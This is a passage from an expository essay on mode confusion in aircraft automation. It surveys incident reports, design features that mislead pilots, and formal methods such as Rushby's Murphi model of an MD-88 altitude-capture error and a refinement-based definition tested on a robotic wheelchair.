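Rodriguez and colleagues are cautious about this premise. For their descent example, they suggest indications that show the pilot when the automation stops and resumes the descent. They say only that this "might lessen" the likelihood of an error, because the automation would still change mode by itself. Deleting the automatic level-off would remove the chance of misreading it, but the pilot would then have to deal with the excess speed.

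BASI suggested a much broader change, asking design authorities to consider requiring both a visual and an audible signal for every mode change in the flight management system. It based this proposal on pilots' complaints and did not test it.

Software changes can also cause errors. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 54 reports concerned flight management computers that rejected pilots' entries. The airline was flying with three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry. Each version might have been reasonable by itself, but pilots had to switch between them, often under time pressure.

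A redesign that eliminated the error would show that the design had contributed to it, but not that the original specification was at fault. A training course might have eliminated the same error without any change to the aircraft. Whether the omission counts as a fault still depends on what the specification should have contained.

### Objections to the argument

Most crews cope with the same design. The pilots in the Dutch survey typically flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one per 110 flights, and most of the surprises were harmless. If a specification were seriously defective, one might expect its daily users to have more trouble.

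Woods and Sarter reply that expertise hides the defects. Instructors warn pilots about awkward features, and airlines write policies to avoid them or tell crews not to use them. Ordinary flights also seldom test the weak points. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. This is a good reply as long as someone can point to the policies and warnings. If every uneventful flight were treated as a case of pilots making up for bad design, no safety record could be evidence that the design was good.

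Investigators also regularly find that pilots were not monitoring their instruments. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), BASI's successor, investigated a flight with 66 passengers on which the captain had accidentally left the speed selector in manual mode before departure. As the aircraft climbed through 1,200 feet at 144 knots, the automation changed mode and began to aim for the manually selected speed of 125 knots. The first officer was not monitoring the airspeed effectively and at first did not notice the aircraft slowing. Watching the airspeed is one of a pilot's most basic duties, and the display is not ambiguous. *NTSB Cites Pilot Actions in Atlas Crash* (Thurber, 2020) likewise reports that a Boeing 767 crashed in 2019 because go-around mode was accidentally activated and the pilots responded to it incorrectly.

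Trained pilots can look at a display and still miss what has changed. When Sarter and Woods simulated the loss of the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, the related symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. In BASI's survey, about a fifth of pilots did not agree that they look at the mode annunciator when they want to know what the aircraft is doing. A specification that relies on every pilot reading the annunciator is therefore unrealistic.

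Poor monitoring and a poor specification can contribute to the same event. In the flight the ATSB investigated, the first officer should have noticed the falling airspeed, but the captain's mistake had no effect on the target speed until the automation changed mode by itself. The case against a crew is strongest when they missed prominent, familiar information such as airspeed, and weaker when they missed a small change in a label.

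The argument can also be unfair to designers. Woods and Sarter warn that reviewers who know how an accident ended find it easy to ask how the crew could have missed a critical piece of information. Writing the missing requirement is just as easy after the accident, but the designers had to consider many possible situations without knowing which one would matter. Designers also told Woods and Sarter that they were constrained by factors such as cost, deadlines, regulations, suppliers' standard designs and compatibility with earlier aircraft.

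A fairer test is what the designers could have known at the time. Airbus had designed its autopilot modification before the Nagoya accident, so that hazard was visible beforehand. Joshi and colleagues assume that some design features are more likely than others to cause mode confusion. If designers can look for those features in advance, it is reasonable to expect them to do so. This works only if the search picks out the dangerous features, because a list that flagged hundreds of harmless mode changes would help designers little.

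The term "automation surprise" is also problematic. An accident report described by the Flight Safety Foundation called a captain's actions "symptomatic of 'automation surprise'", probably because of a lack of "mode appreciation". This comes close to saying that the automation confused the captain because the captain did not understand it. De Boer and Dekker's survey used the term broadly, for any occasion when a pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One pilot said that an aircraft's turn back towards the start of an approach was surprising for a fraction of a second, even though the reason for it was clear.

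De Boer and Dekker criticise terms such as "complacency" for blaming operators without explaining anything. "Requirements fault" could become just as empty if people applied it to every surprise. The term explains an event only if the analyst can identify the transition that the operator did not expect, the information that would have made it predictable, and the part of the specification that failed to provide it. Rodriguez and colleagues do this for their descent example.

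### When a surprise is not a requirements fault

Several kinds of evidence would show that the specification was not at fault. The simplest is proof that the system did not meet it. For example, a defective panel on another Air Inter A320 passed wrong values to the autopilot. This may well have surprised the crew, but the fault was in the equipment.

If the pilot understood the modes and the display was clear, the error may have been a slip of the hand. Australian Aviation's *Late-night button mix-up caused unstable approach on Alliance E-Jet* reports an ATSB investigation of such a case. The first officer had "a correct understanding of the situation" but accidentally pressed the flight path angle button, which disengaged the approach mode. The crew spent the next ten seconds trying to resolve the mode change, and the aircraft strayed too far from its approach path.

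Button layout is also part of a design, though. FlightGlobal reports another flight on which the pilot accidentally switched to flight path angle mode, this time from flight level change, and the captain did not notice because he was looking outside. Two slips are not enough to show that the layout is at fault. If pilots pressed this button by mistake much more often than similar buttons on other aircraft, there would again be reason to suspect the specification.

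Investigators could also put other pilots in the same situation, with the same displays and training. If nearly all of them predicted what the automation would do, or noticed in time what it was doing, the problem was probably with the original crew, who might have been tired, distracted or badly trained.

BASI found that pilots based in Asia were less likely to report having selected a wrong mode than pilots based in Australia and New Zealand. It suggested a link with clearer company guidelines on mode selection, which most of the Asian-based pilots said they had. The difference could also come from how willing pilots were to admit mistakes. But if one airline's crews really made an error much less often than another's on identical aircraft, procedures or training would explain more of the difference than the specification would.

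The most direct test would be to give pilots the information that the specification left out. If they kept making the same error at the same rate, the omission was probably not the cause.

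## Design features that make mode confusion likely

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, attributes mode error to a combination of a user who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Designers cannot predict when a user will lose track, but they can search a specification for features that have misled people before. Leveson and colleagues (1997) proposed six such features in *Analyzing Software Specifications for Mode Confusion Potential*: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on operator authority and unintended side effects.

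Engineers from NASA and the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins applied the list to a flight guidance system, which calculates steering commands for the active modes. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) describes the system as hypothetical but realistic. Joshi and colleagues later analysed a similar specification and added two features to the list, hidden modes and ignored commands.

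### Ambiguous interfaces

An interface is ambiguous if the system interprets an entry differently from how the user intended, or if one display can mean several conditions. The A320 panel at Strasbourg had both problems, because one knob and one window served two kinds of descent.

Miller and Potts found a similar control in their system. Turning a wheel on the panel changes the angle of the nose in pitch mode and the rate of climb or descent in vertical speed mode. In altitude hold, turning it switches the system to pitch mode. Using one wheel for several functions saves space on a crowded panel, and turning it may be an intuitive way to leave an altitude. Miller and Potts left it to pilots and human factors experts to decide whether the arrangement would confuse anyone.

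To find such controls, an analyst lists every input whose effect depends on the current mode or on other inputs. The list for this system includes the flight director switch. When the autopilot is off, the switch can remove both the steering guidance and the mode labels from the display. When the autopilot is on, the switch removes only the guidance, because regulations require the labels to stay.

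A display may also use the same symbol for two behaviours. Feary (2007), in *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification*, gives the example of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The true cause of the accident may never be known, but the crew had probably armed the inertial navigation system, and the conditions for it to take control were never met. According to Feary, the display looked the same whether the system was armed or engaged.

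### Inconsistent behaviour

In a consistent system, similar tasks need similar actions. People who have learned how one button works will expect the next one to work the same way, so an exception is likely to surprise them. In Miller and Potts's system, a second press of the heading, navigation or vertical speed button turns that mode off. The go-around switch only turns its mode on, so the pilot has to leave go-around mode another way. An expectation of consistency may explain why six of Sarter and Woods's pilots thought that a second press of the approach button would cancel approach mode on the 737.

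The approach modes in Miller and Potts's system contain a less obvious inconsistency. The lateral approach mode, which lines the aircraft up with the runway, takes control as soon as it is armed. The vertical approach mode, which controls the descent, instead waits while another mode flies the aircraft. A pilot who then selects a different lateral mode cancels the lateral approach, but can change the vertical mode without cancelling the vertical approach. Several inspections of the written specification missed this difference, which became obvious once the modes were drawn as diagrams.

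Inconsistency is hard to define in general, so analysts have to look for particular forms of it. For example, they can check whether every mode button turns its mode off as well as on.

### Indirect mode changes

An indirect mode change is easy to miss because the operator has done nothing at that moment that would prompt a look at the display. Finding such changes in a specification is fairly simple, and Joshi and colleagues recommend checking which inputs from sources other than the operator, such as sensor readings, can change a mode.

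Feary separates armed behaviours, which an operator sets up in advance, from automatic behaviours, which need no operator action, such as an increase in thrust when an aircraft flies too slowly. Armed behaviours are troublesome mainly because of the delay before they take effect. One that engages as soon as the operator arms it is unlikely to cause confusion.

### Lack of feedback and hidden modes

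Operators need to know which mode is active and which changes are pending. In Miller and Potts's system, the main display looked the same whether the pilot had armed navigation mode or approach mode, and only the lights around the buttons differed. Miller and Potts suggested an extra label for approach mode. An analyst can check for this problem by looking for any two combinations of modes that produce the same display.

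Feary cites an earlier experiment in which experienced pilots knew little about autopilot behaviours that had similar labels. Their predictions improved significantly when the display matched what the autopilot was doing. This is some evidence that supplying missing information can reduce errors, at least in prediction.

A hidden mode changes how the system responds to inputs but does not appear on the display. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that entering a hidden mode is technically an indirect mode change without an annunciation, but they list hidden modes separately because incidents of mode confusion seem to involve them so often.

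Joshi and colleagues again used the flight director switch as their example. The mode labels disappear only when both pilots' flight directors are off, so a captain who presses the switch cannot predict the result without looking at the co-pilot's display. They doubted that this would cause much confusion. The Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco had a similar dependence on both flight directors, which was more serious because it affected the control of airspeed.

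To find hidden modes, an analyst checks whether the information available to the pilot is enough to predict what each input will do.

### Limits on authority and ignored commands

To keep the machine out of danger, some systems limit what operators can do. Such a limit can block a manoeuvre needed in an emergency, or surprise a pilot who does not know that it applies. Pilots can also come to rely on a limit that is missing in one mode.

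The 1994 crash of an Airbus A330 on a test flight at Toulouse involved a missing limit. Butler, Miller and colleagues explain in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion* that the autopilot changed unexpectedly during a simulated engine failure to altitude capture, the only mode without protection against extreme pitch. They class this as inconsistent behaviour, which shows how much the categories overlap. A list of modes and transitions would not have revealed the problem, because the protection belonged to the control laws, which calculate the steering commands in each mode.

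Joshi and colleagues added ignored commands to the list of these design features. A command is usually ignored because it is meaningless in the current mode. If the system doesn't show that it rejected the command, the operator may assume it was accepted. When the reason for the rejection is obvious, though, a message would only be a distraction. Analysts can find ignored commands by looking for inputs that produce no visible change.

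The number of ignored commands depends on what counts as a change. Miller and Potts counted a command as ignored if it did not alter the flight director or any lateral or vertical mode, and found seven cases. One was turning the wheel in pitch mode, although this does change the target pitch. Another was pressing the go-around switch when go-around mode was already active, but few pilots would expect that to do anything. Turning the wheel while the flight director is off is more likely to confuse pilots, because no vertical mode is active to respond.

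Ignored commands can also be very common. In a simulated airliner autopilot that Feary tested, the vertical speed button was the only control participants used that always had an effect, so a search for ignored commands would have flagged every other control they used.

### Unintended side effects

An action has an unintended side effect if it does what the operator wanted and also something they did not anticipate. For example, entering a new target might change the mode, or entering new data might erase related data. The A320 button at Strasbourg had such a side effect because it changed the lateral mode along with the vertical one.

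Many side effects are useful. Selecting a function may also turn on a system that was off, which saves a step. An operator who expects this may be confused if it does not happen. Joshi and colleagues suggest listing each input's main effect and then everything else it changes. Even for the flight director switch, the people who wrote the full specification had difficulty predicting every effect without automated analysis.

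### A descent with two of these features

Rodriguez and colleagues considered all six categories in their partly invented example of an aircraft that levels off during a descent. They published two findings, an indirect mode change and an inconsistency.

Suppose the computer is guiding the aircraft down a calculated path at a target speed of 240 knots, and a 250-knot limit applies below 10,000 feet. If the speed rises more than five knots above the target, to over 245, the message "ADD DRAG" appears on the navigation display. The pilot is expected to extend the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft.

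If the aircraft is still flying faster than 250 knots at 10,750 feet, the automation changes from "Descent Path" mode to "Descent Path Overspeed" mode. It replaces the target altitude with 10,000 feet and levels the aircraft off until it slows to 247 knots.

This is an indirect mode change because only the aircraft's speed and altitude trigger it. It also lacks feedback because the mode annunciator does not change.

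The inconsistency appears when the aircraft is too slow. At 235 knots, five below the target, the message changes to "REDUCE DRAG", but the pilot does not have to do anything. If the speed falls to 230, the automation adds thrust by itself.

The two messages look like a pair of instructions, but only "ADD DRAG" requires a response. A pilot who is used to the automation correcting low speed might wait for it to correct high speed too. The aircraft could then be flying too fast when it reaches 10,750 feet and level off unexpectedly, so the inconsistency could make the indirect mode change more likely. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed the inconsistency because their diagram of the pilot's tasks had a step for the speed brakes on one side and no matching step on the other.

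They also compared the pilot's guide with their specification of the automation. The definitions of cruise and early descent were ambiguous, and the two documents gave different conditions for moving from one to the other. Even a pilot who had learned the guide perfectly could therefore have been wrong about when the descent would begin.

### Harmless and dangerous mode changes

Designers could avoid indirect mode changes only by giving up much of what automation is for. Joshi and colleagues point out that these changes are a natural consequence of delegating tasks. If an autopilot could not change mode by itself, a pilot climbing to 8,000 feet would have to start levelling off at the right moment, which altitude capture is meant to do. Automatic low-speed protection would also be of little use if it needed a command from a crew who had not noticed the danger.

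Analysts have to decide which changes could lead an operator to do the wrong thing or fail to act. There is no formula for this. Miller and Potts recommend that designers, pilots and human factors experts judge each case together, because a design may have good reasons behind it that the specification does not show.

The three indirect mode changes that Miller and Potts found in their own system differ considerably. One occurs when navigation mode has been armed for a minimum time and becomes ready to pick up a radio signal. Miller and Potts thought that a crew could hardly detect this change and that it probably should not count as a mode change. Another occurs when navigation mode picks up the signal and starts to follow it, which the crew has requested and presumably expects.

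The remaining change happens when the aircraft exceeds its speed limit while the flight director is off. The system turns the flight director on and, in the version that Butler and colleagues analysed, activates the roll and pitch modes. This change deserves the closest review because the crew has not armed anything and may be busy with the excess speed. But it makes the mode labels appear, so the crew has a chance to notice it.

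The same considerations suggest that the level-off in the descent example is more dangerous, because the pilot has not armed it and the mode annunciator does not show it. It also happens when the pilot already has a speed problem, and Sarter and Woods's pilots had most of their trouble in pressured situations like this. An unfamiliar change matters much less if it does not alter the operator's next action.

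### Evidence for the list

According to Joshi and colleagues, Leveson's group based its categories on Sarter and Woods's surveys and simulator experiments. Later researchers added examples from other publications. In *A methodology for improving mode awareness in flight guidance design*, for example, Miller, Barber and colleagues (2002) drew up a checklist from a literature review and applied it to a flight guidance specification. The longer lists therefore do not independently confirm the original one.

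This evidence shows that the features were present when people became confused, but not how often the same features cause no trouble. Measuring that would require a comparison with designs that pilots understand well. The list also probably omits features that have not yet caused a reported problem.

Feary tested whether features of this kind predict difficulty for new users. The 18 participants had at least a private pilot's licence and 200 hours of flying. They used simulations of an airliner autopilot and a remote control for a television and video recorder. For each task, software counted five kinds of feature: inputs that change meaning, inputs that do nothing, armed behaviours, automatic behaviours and similar feedback.

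Feary then ranked the tasks by number of features and by difficulty, and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, in which 1 means an exact match. The correlation was 0.97 for the remote control but only 0.53 for the autopilot, which was too weak to be statistically significant. The number of features was a better predictor of which questions about the autopilot's next behaviour participants would get wrong, with a correlation of 0.95. However, that correlation is based on only four questions, because Feary excluded two others after finding that the simulation was not realistic enough for participants to answer them fairly.

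Feary gave every feature the same weight, although some seemed to cause more trouble than others, and knew of no established way to measure the difference. The results suggest that a task with one such feature is harder than a task with none, but that the number of features is a less reliable guide to which of two complicated tasks will be harder. Designers can reasonably use the list to decide what to examine, but a design with ten flagged features is not necessarily worse than one with five.

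The list also leaves out some likely causes. Charles Billings, whose work on cockpit automation Miller and Potts summarise, included poor training and the number of modes among the sources of confusion. Even if an aircraft's modes are clear and consistent, there could be too many for its pilots to learn.

Tony Lambregts, an FAA specialist in automated controls, attributed the number of modes to the autopilot and autothrottle being designed separately. Pitch and thrust both affect an aircraft's speed and its path, so designers have to add modes to coordinate the two systems. Lambregts argued that a single system controlling both would need far fewer modes. A designer would not arrive at that solution by checking the existing modes one at a time.

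Miller and Potts also report that 74% of the errors in the MIT study of incident reports involved vertical navigation, where pitch and thrust interact most. Their example left out the complicated vertical navigation modes of recent aircraft, so it did not test the list on the modes that seem to cause the most errors.

Operators' experience with other machines also matters. *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft* (Basnight, 2025) is about aircraft that can hover like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. Most of their pilots will have trained on one or the other, and will bring different mental models to the same cockpit. A response that seems consistent to a helicopter pilot may therefore surprise an aeroplane pilot.

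## Comparing the machine with a mental model by exhaustive search

A list of risky features shows designers where to look, but not whether an operator would mispredict what the machine will do. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, proposed a way to test this directly. An analyst describes the automation as one state machine and a plausible mental model of it as another. A program then runs the two together on every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they disagree. The table for the cordless phone shows the same comparison, done by hand for a single sequence of three events.

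Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, demonstrated the method on an incident that Everett Palmer of NASA had reported. The incident was one of five altitude deviations in a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

### The MD-88 incident

The pitch mode of the MD-88's autopilot determines how the aircraft climbs. Besides vertical speed mode, the autopilot has an indicated airspeed (IAS) mode, in which the aircraft climbs at whatever rate keeps it at a selected speed. In either mode, the aircraft levels off at the target altitude only if altitude capture is armed. The annunciator shows "ALT" when it is.

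Near the target, the autopilot changes by itself to another pitch mode, "ALT CAP", which levels the aircraft off smoothly. This change also disarms ALT. If the pilot then selects vertical speed or IAS mode, the aircraft will climb without limit.

The crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared them to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 as the target altitude, which armed the capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP, and the annunciator's "ARM" window went blank. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode.

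As the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with an altitude warning sounding. His explanation was wrong. Altitude capture had armed, but the autopilot had later disarmed it.

A slide titled *Palmer’s Kill the Capture Event* adds that the pilot wanted a less abrupt level-off. He looked at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the annunciator, then reached for the wheel, and the mode changed as he reached. Closer monitoring would not have prevented the mistake, because nobody can read and react to a new label in a tenth of a second. But it might have helped the crew correct the mistake, since at that rate of climb they had perhaps ten seconds to notice the blank window before they reached 5,000 feet.

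### Building the model

Rushby used Murphi, a program from David Dill's group at Stanford University. The analyst gives Murphi variables, a starting state and rules that change the variables. Murphi applies the rules in every possible order until it has visited every reachable state or found one that violates a stated condition. Specialists would call Murphi a state exploration tool, but such tools are also commonly called model checkers.

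The model has three variables:

- `pitch_mode` is vertical speed, IAS, ALT CAP or altitude hold.
- `capture_armed` is true if the autopilot's altitude capture is armed.
- `ideal_capture` is true if the pilot believes that a capture is in effect.

The first two describe the autopilot and the third describes the mental model. In the mental model, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the capture setting controls whether the climb has a limit. Once the pilot arms the capture, it stays in effect until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot cancels it. The model omits ALT CAP, but this need not cause trouble, because a pilot could know about ALT CAP and regard it as simply how the autopilot carries out a capture.

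Six rules change the variables, four for actions by the pilot and two for the progress of the aircraft.

| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects IAS | Pitch mode becomes IAS | None |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Pitch mode becomes vertical speed | None |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | Pitch mode becomes altitude hold | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture arms, or disarms if already armed | Ideal capture turns on, or off if already on |
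| Aircraft nears the target | If capture is armed, pitch mode becomes ALT CAP and capture disarms | None |
| Aircraft arrives at the target | If pitch mode is ALT CAP or capture is armed, pitch mode becomes altitude hold and capture is off | Ideal capture turns off |

The arrival rule covers armed capture as well as ALT CAP because a pilot might arm the capture when the aircraft is already at the selected altitude. The model contains no altitudes, speeds or rates of climb because studying this change of mode requires knowing only whether the aircraft is near the target or has reached it.

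Rushby did not know how closely these rules matched the real autopilot and intended them only to explain the method. One difference is that the captain in the simulator armed the capture by entering an altitude, whereas the pilot in the model presses a button.

The last ingredient is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state:

`ideal_capture = (capture_armed | pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

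The vertical bar means "or". The autopilot is set to level off at the target if capture is armed or if it has already entered ALT CAP. The invariant requires the pilot to expect a capture in exactly those states.

### The first error trace

Murphi found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer. Its output, called an error trace, lists the events that lead to the disagreement.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Ideal capture |
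|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | ALT CAP | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

After the third line, the invariant still holds. Capture is no longer armed, but the pitch mode is ALT CAP, so the aircraft will level off as the pilot believes. The pilot's next action removes ALT CAP. The pilot still believes the aircraft will level off, but the autopilot is no longer set to do so. The same sequence occurred in the simulator.

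Rushby and colleagues made the same comparison with diagrams. Their mental model has three states: capture active, capture not active and altitude hold. The autopilot has four, because an active capture can be either armed or in progress. When they merged those two, the autopilot's diagram matched the mental model's except for an extra arrow from "capture active" to "capture not active". Selecting vertical speed or IAS could cause this change, which the mental model does not allow.

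*Murphi busts an altitude* (Palmer, 1999) describes a Murphi model of the pilot, autopilot and aircraft. The requirement was that the pilot should know how the machine would behave in the near future, and it failed on the sequence of events recorded in the simulator. This agreement is weak confirmation because Palmer and Rushby worked together and both knew about the incident when they built their models. The repairs are a better test of the method because there the search found problems that an earlier analysis had not reported.

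### Repairing the autopilot

Leveson and Palmer (1997) did that earlier analysis in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*. They wrote a formal but readable specification of the autopilot, examined it by hand for risky features, and found the indirect change to ALT CAP and its confusing effect on the armed capture.

Rushby translated their two-part repair into the terms of the Murphi model. Capture would disarm when the autopilot entered altitude hold, instead of when it entered ALT CAP. When the aircraft reached the target altitude, the autopilot would change to altitude hold if capture was armed, whatever the pitch mode. ALT CAP would then be just a way of flying the last part of the climb, and a pilot who left it early would still have capture armed.

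The repair removed the original surprise but created another. If the pilot arms the capture and then selects altitude hold before reaching the target, the repaired autopilot disarms the capture while the pilot still believes it is armed. A pilot who then resumed the climb could go straight through the target, as the crew in the simulator did. Leveson and Palmer's own specification contains this problem, so the translation did not introduce it. They had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals and that the autopilot's designers would have to check.

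Rushby decided that altitude hold should suspend a capture without cancelling it, so that capture would take effect again when the pilot resumed the climb. This matched both the mental model and the original rules, so he undid the part of the repair that made altitude hold cancel a capture and kept the rest.

Murphi then found a third surprise. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the target and enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. Capture disarms, but the autopilot remains in ALT CAP and continues to level off, so the pilot wrongly believes that the capture has been cancelled. The original rules had a related fault, since pressing the button during ALT CAP would have armed the capture again when the pilot meant to cancel it. Leveson and Palmer's specification used a push-pull button, which avoids this sequence, though Rushby suspected that it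 had a similar problem.

No solution was obviously best, so for simplicity Rushby made the system ignore the capture button during ALT CAP. Murphi then explored seven states and found no error. Six of the states pair one of three pitch modes (vertical speed, IAS or altitude hold) with capture either armed or not armed. The seventh is ALT CAP with capture armed.

The last change could itself cause confusion, because the final design now ignores the button during ALT CAP, and ignored commands are on Joshi and colleagues' list of features that can confuse operators. Murphi reported no error because the new condition applies to the whole rule, so the button also stops affecting the modelled pilot's belief. This amounts to assuming that the pilot knows the button does nothing during ALT CAP, although the original mental model did not include ALT CAP at all. A real pilot who did not know this could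 press the button, expect the capture to end and be surprised when the aircraft levelled off.

### A forgetful pilot and an indicator light

So far the pilot in the model has a simple view of the autopilot but a perfect memory. To represent a forgetful pilot, Rushby added a rule called "whoops", which can reverse `ideal_capture` at any moment. The pilot then becomes convinced of the wrong answer about whether a capture is in effect, rather than just forgetting. With this rule, Murphi found numerous errors.

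Rushby then added a light to the model that is on exactly when capture is armed. The pilot looks at the light before every action and believes whatever it indicates. Rushby also relaxed the test, so that the pilot's belief had to match the autopilot only immediately after the pilot acts, when the pilot most needs to predict the action's consequences. Murphi found no errors in this version. Rushby concluded that the design would not surprise a forgetful pilot who followed the light, or a pilot with a perfect memory who ignored it.

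The relaxed test misses a pilot who forgets and then does nothing. If capture is off but the pilot comes to believe it is on, the aircraft can climb through its target without the pilot taking any action that would prompt a look at the light. Rushby checked for this kind of failure separately, by requiring the aircraft to be in altitude hold whenever an expected capture ends on arrival. The final design passes this check only if the "whoops" rule never fires. Sarter and Woods's warning that pilots can now get into trouble by doing nothing applies here.

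The model also treats looking at the light and acting on it as a single step. In the simulator, the autopilot changed mode between the two. The ARM window already showed whether capture was armed, so a light with the same information would probably not have helped that captain. The change to the mode logic would have helped him more, because it keeps capture armed after the autopilot enters ALT CAP.

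### Why a loose model can still find faults

The model allows some physically impossible sequences, such as the aircraft arriving at the target altitude and then nearing it, or nearing it several times in a row. Analysts often deliberately leave out the restrictions that would rule out such sequences. If the loose model has no state that violates the invariant, a more realistic version cannot have one either, because it allows only some of the same behavior. The loose model can produce an occasional false alarm, which the analyst can remove by adding the missing restriction.

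This reasoning holds only if the loose model includes everything the real machine can do, so it gives no protection if the analyst has left out a mode or misunderstood a rule. It also works only for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. It does not work for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, because removing possible behaviour might remove the good outcome.

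Airlines and manufacturers usually look for automation surprises by having test pilots fly a simulation. A test pilot is a much more realistic stand-in for an ordinary pilot than a true-or-false variable is, but can try only a small fraction of the possible situations. Rushby argues that searching a simplified model completely tends to expose more faults than testing part of the real system, and recommends using both. The evidence for this comes from computer hardware and communication protocols, where Murphi routinely explores tens of millions of states. The versions of the MD-88 model had between 7 and 14 states, so they show that the method works but not that it can handle a whole autopilot.

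### Why the mental model is a state machine

Model checkers usually compare a state machine with a logical formula. Leveson and Palmer described the pilot's mental model as a link between arming the capture and eventually reaching the altitude and holding it. That description seems to suit a logical formula, because temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, has an operator for "eventually".

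Rushby found that such formulas soon became awkward. The pilot expects the aircraft to reach and hold the altitude only if nobody cancels the capture, and Rushby thought this condition was difficult to express. He may have overstated the problem, since a formula can require every arming to lead to either a capture or a cancellation. However, each further detail of the pilot's expectations would need another such clause, whereas a state machine treats cancelling as just another event.

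His other practical reason is more persuasive. A formula about reaching an altitude can be checked only in a model that represents climbing, because otherwise the modelled aircraft might never reach it. The invariant avoids this problem by comparing one set of modes with another. It is also a safety property, since it requires only that a disagreement never occur, so the model can be loosely specified.

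Rushby also gives a psychological reason. Researchers introduced the concept of a mental model because deductive rules had proved a poor description of how people think. Butler and colleagues expressed users' expectations as formulas, so they could represent only a simple kind of user.

### A stricter definition

Rushby's invariant applies to one autopilot. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) defines mode confusion mathematically for any system that a person and a machine control together. The definition compares the machine's behaviour as the user perceives it, P, with the behaviour the user expects, S.

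A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform next. P refines S if both of these conditions hold:

- traces(P) ⊆ traces(S)
- failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The first condition rules out unexpected events, and the second rules out the absence of expected ones.

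In Bredereke and Lankenau's telephone example, a caller who has just dialled expects either a tone indicating that the other phone is ringing or a busy tone. A phone that always gave the busy tone would satisfy both conditions, since the caller was prepared for it. If the caller's own phone rang instead, it would violate the first condition. If it stayed silent, it would violate the second, because it would give neither expected tone.

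An automation surprise is possible whenever P does not refine S. For mode confusion, the analyst first reduces both descriptions to what matters for safety and then makes the same comparison. The study of the automated wheelchair Rolland, for example, reduced a range of speeds from −42 to 84 centimetres per second to "standstill", "slow" and "fast". This reduction keeps trivial surprises from counting as mode confusion, but the result depends on what the analyst judges relevant to safety.

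Bredereke and Lankenau's definition is more precise than Rushby's invariant but in one respect less demanding. The invariant is an equality, so the pilot's belief has to match the autopilot exactly. Their definition uses refinement, which works in one direction only and allows the user to be unsure. A pilot who knew only that turning the wheel near the target might cancel the capture would fail Rushby's test but would not be confused by their definition. They suspect that other researchers insist on an exact match because of the software they used, since FDR was the only model checker that could test this kind of refinement. Rushby agrees that tools of FDR's type compare two descriptions more directly than Murphi does.

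The definition also separates four causes of mode confusion. The user may have wrong knowledge of the machine, leave out something important when concentrating on safety, fail to perceive an event, or lose track of the current mode. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson had objected that the real problem was often selective perception, in which people notice mainly what confirms the mode they expect. Bredereke and Lankenau count this as a failure to perceive an event, but admit that it would be difficult to describe exactly what such a person would miss.

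Bredereke and Lankenau found three problems when they analysed Rolland. They found one of them while writing down what the user could see. When the wheelchair turns, its back swings outwards and may approach an obstacle behind the user's head. The software then changes course for no reason that the user can see. They suggested a light to show when the software is avoiding an obstacle.

FDR found the other two. In the first, the user pushes the joystick forward and then to the right before feeling the wheelchair respond to the first command. This hardly matters in practice, because at 6 kilometres per hour the user senses the response before driving becomes difficult. The second was more serious. The user believed that the wheels always straightened when the wheelchair stopped and that he could not turn them until it moved again. In fact he could steer while stationary, and might sometimes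 need to do so to get round an obstacle.

The user was Lankenau himself. He knew the wheelchair well and had read its source code, but still had a false belief about it. The researchers resolved this problem by correcting his mental model rather than changing the wheelchair. After dealing with all three problems, they had FDR search about 100,000 states, and it found no further mode confusion. That result is a proof only for Lankenau's mental model as they had written it down, and only while his beliefs stay the same.

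Whether a misread mode is a requirements fault also partly depends on the correction. An error trace shows that the descriptions of the machine and the mental model disagree, but somebody still has to decide which one to change. Rushby mostly changed the autopilot, while Bredereke and Lankenau mostly changed what the user knew.

### Whether anyone can know a pilot's mental model

The main objection to these methods is that the mental model is guesswork. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that extracting a person's mental model is difficult and expensive. People keep learning and forgetting, and they may describe one belief in an interview but act on another. During a task, they use only the knowledge that seems relevant.

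Rushby (2001) replies in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* that analysts do not need to know what any particular operator believes. He attributes most reported surprises to designs so poor that "no plausible mental model" could represent them accurately. To expose such a design, analysts need only a generic user model and the assumption that the system follows reasonably simple and regular rules.

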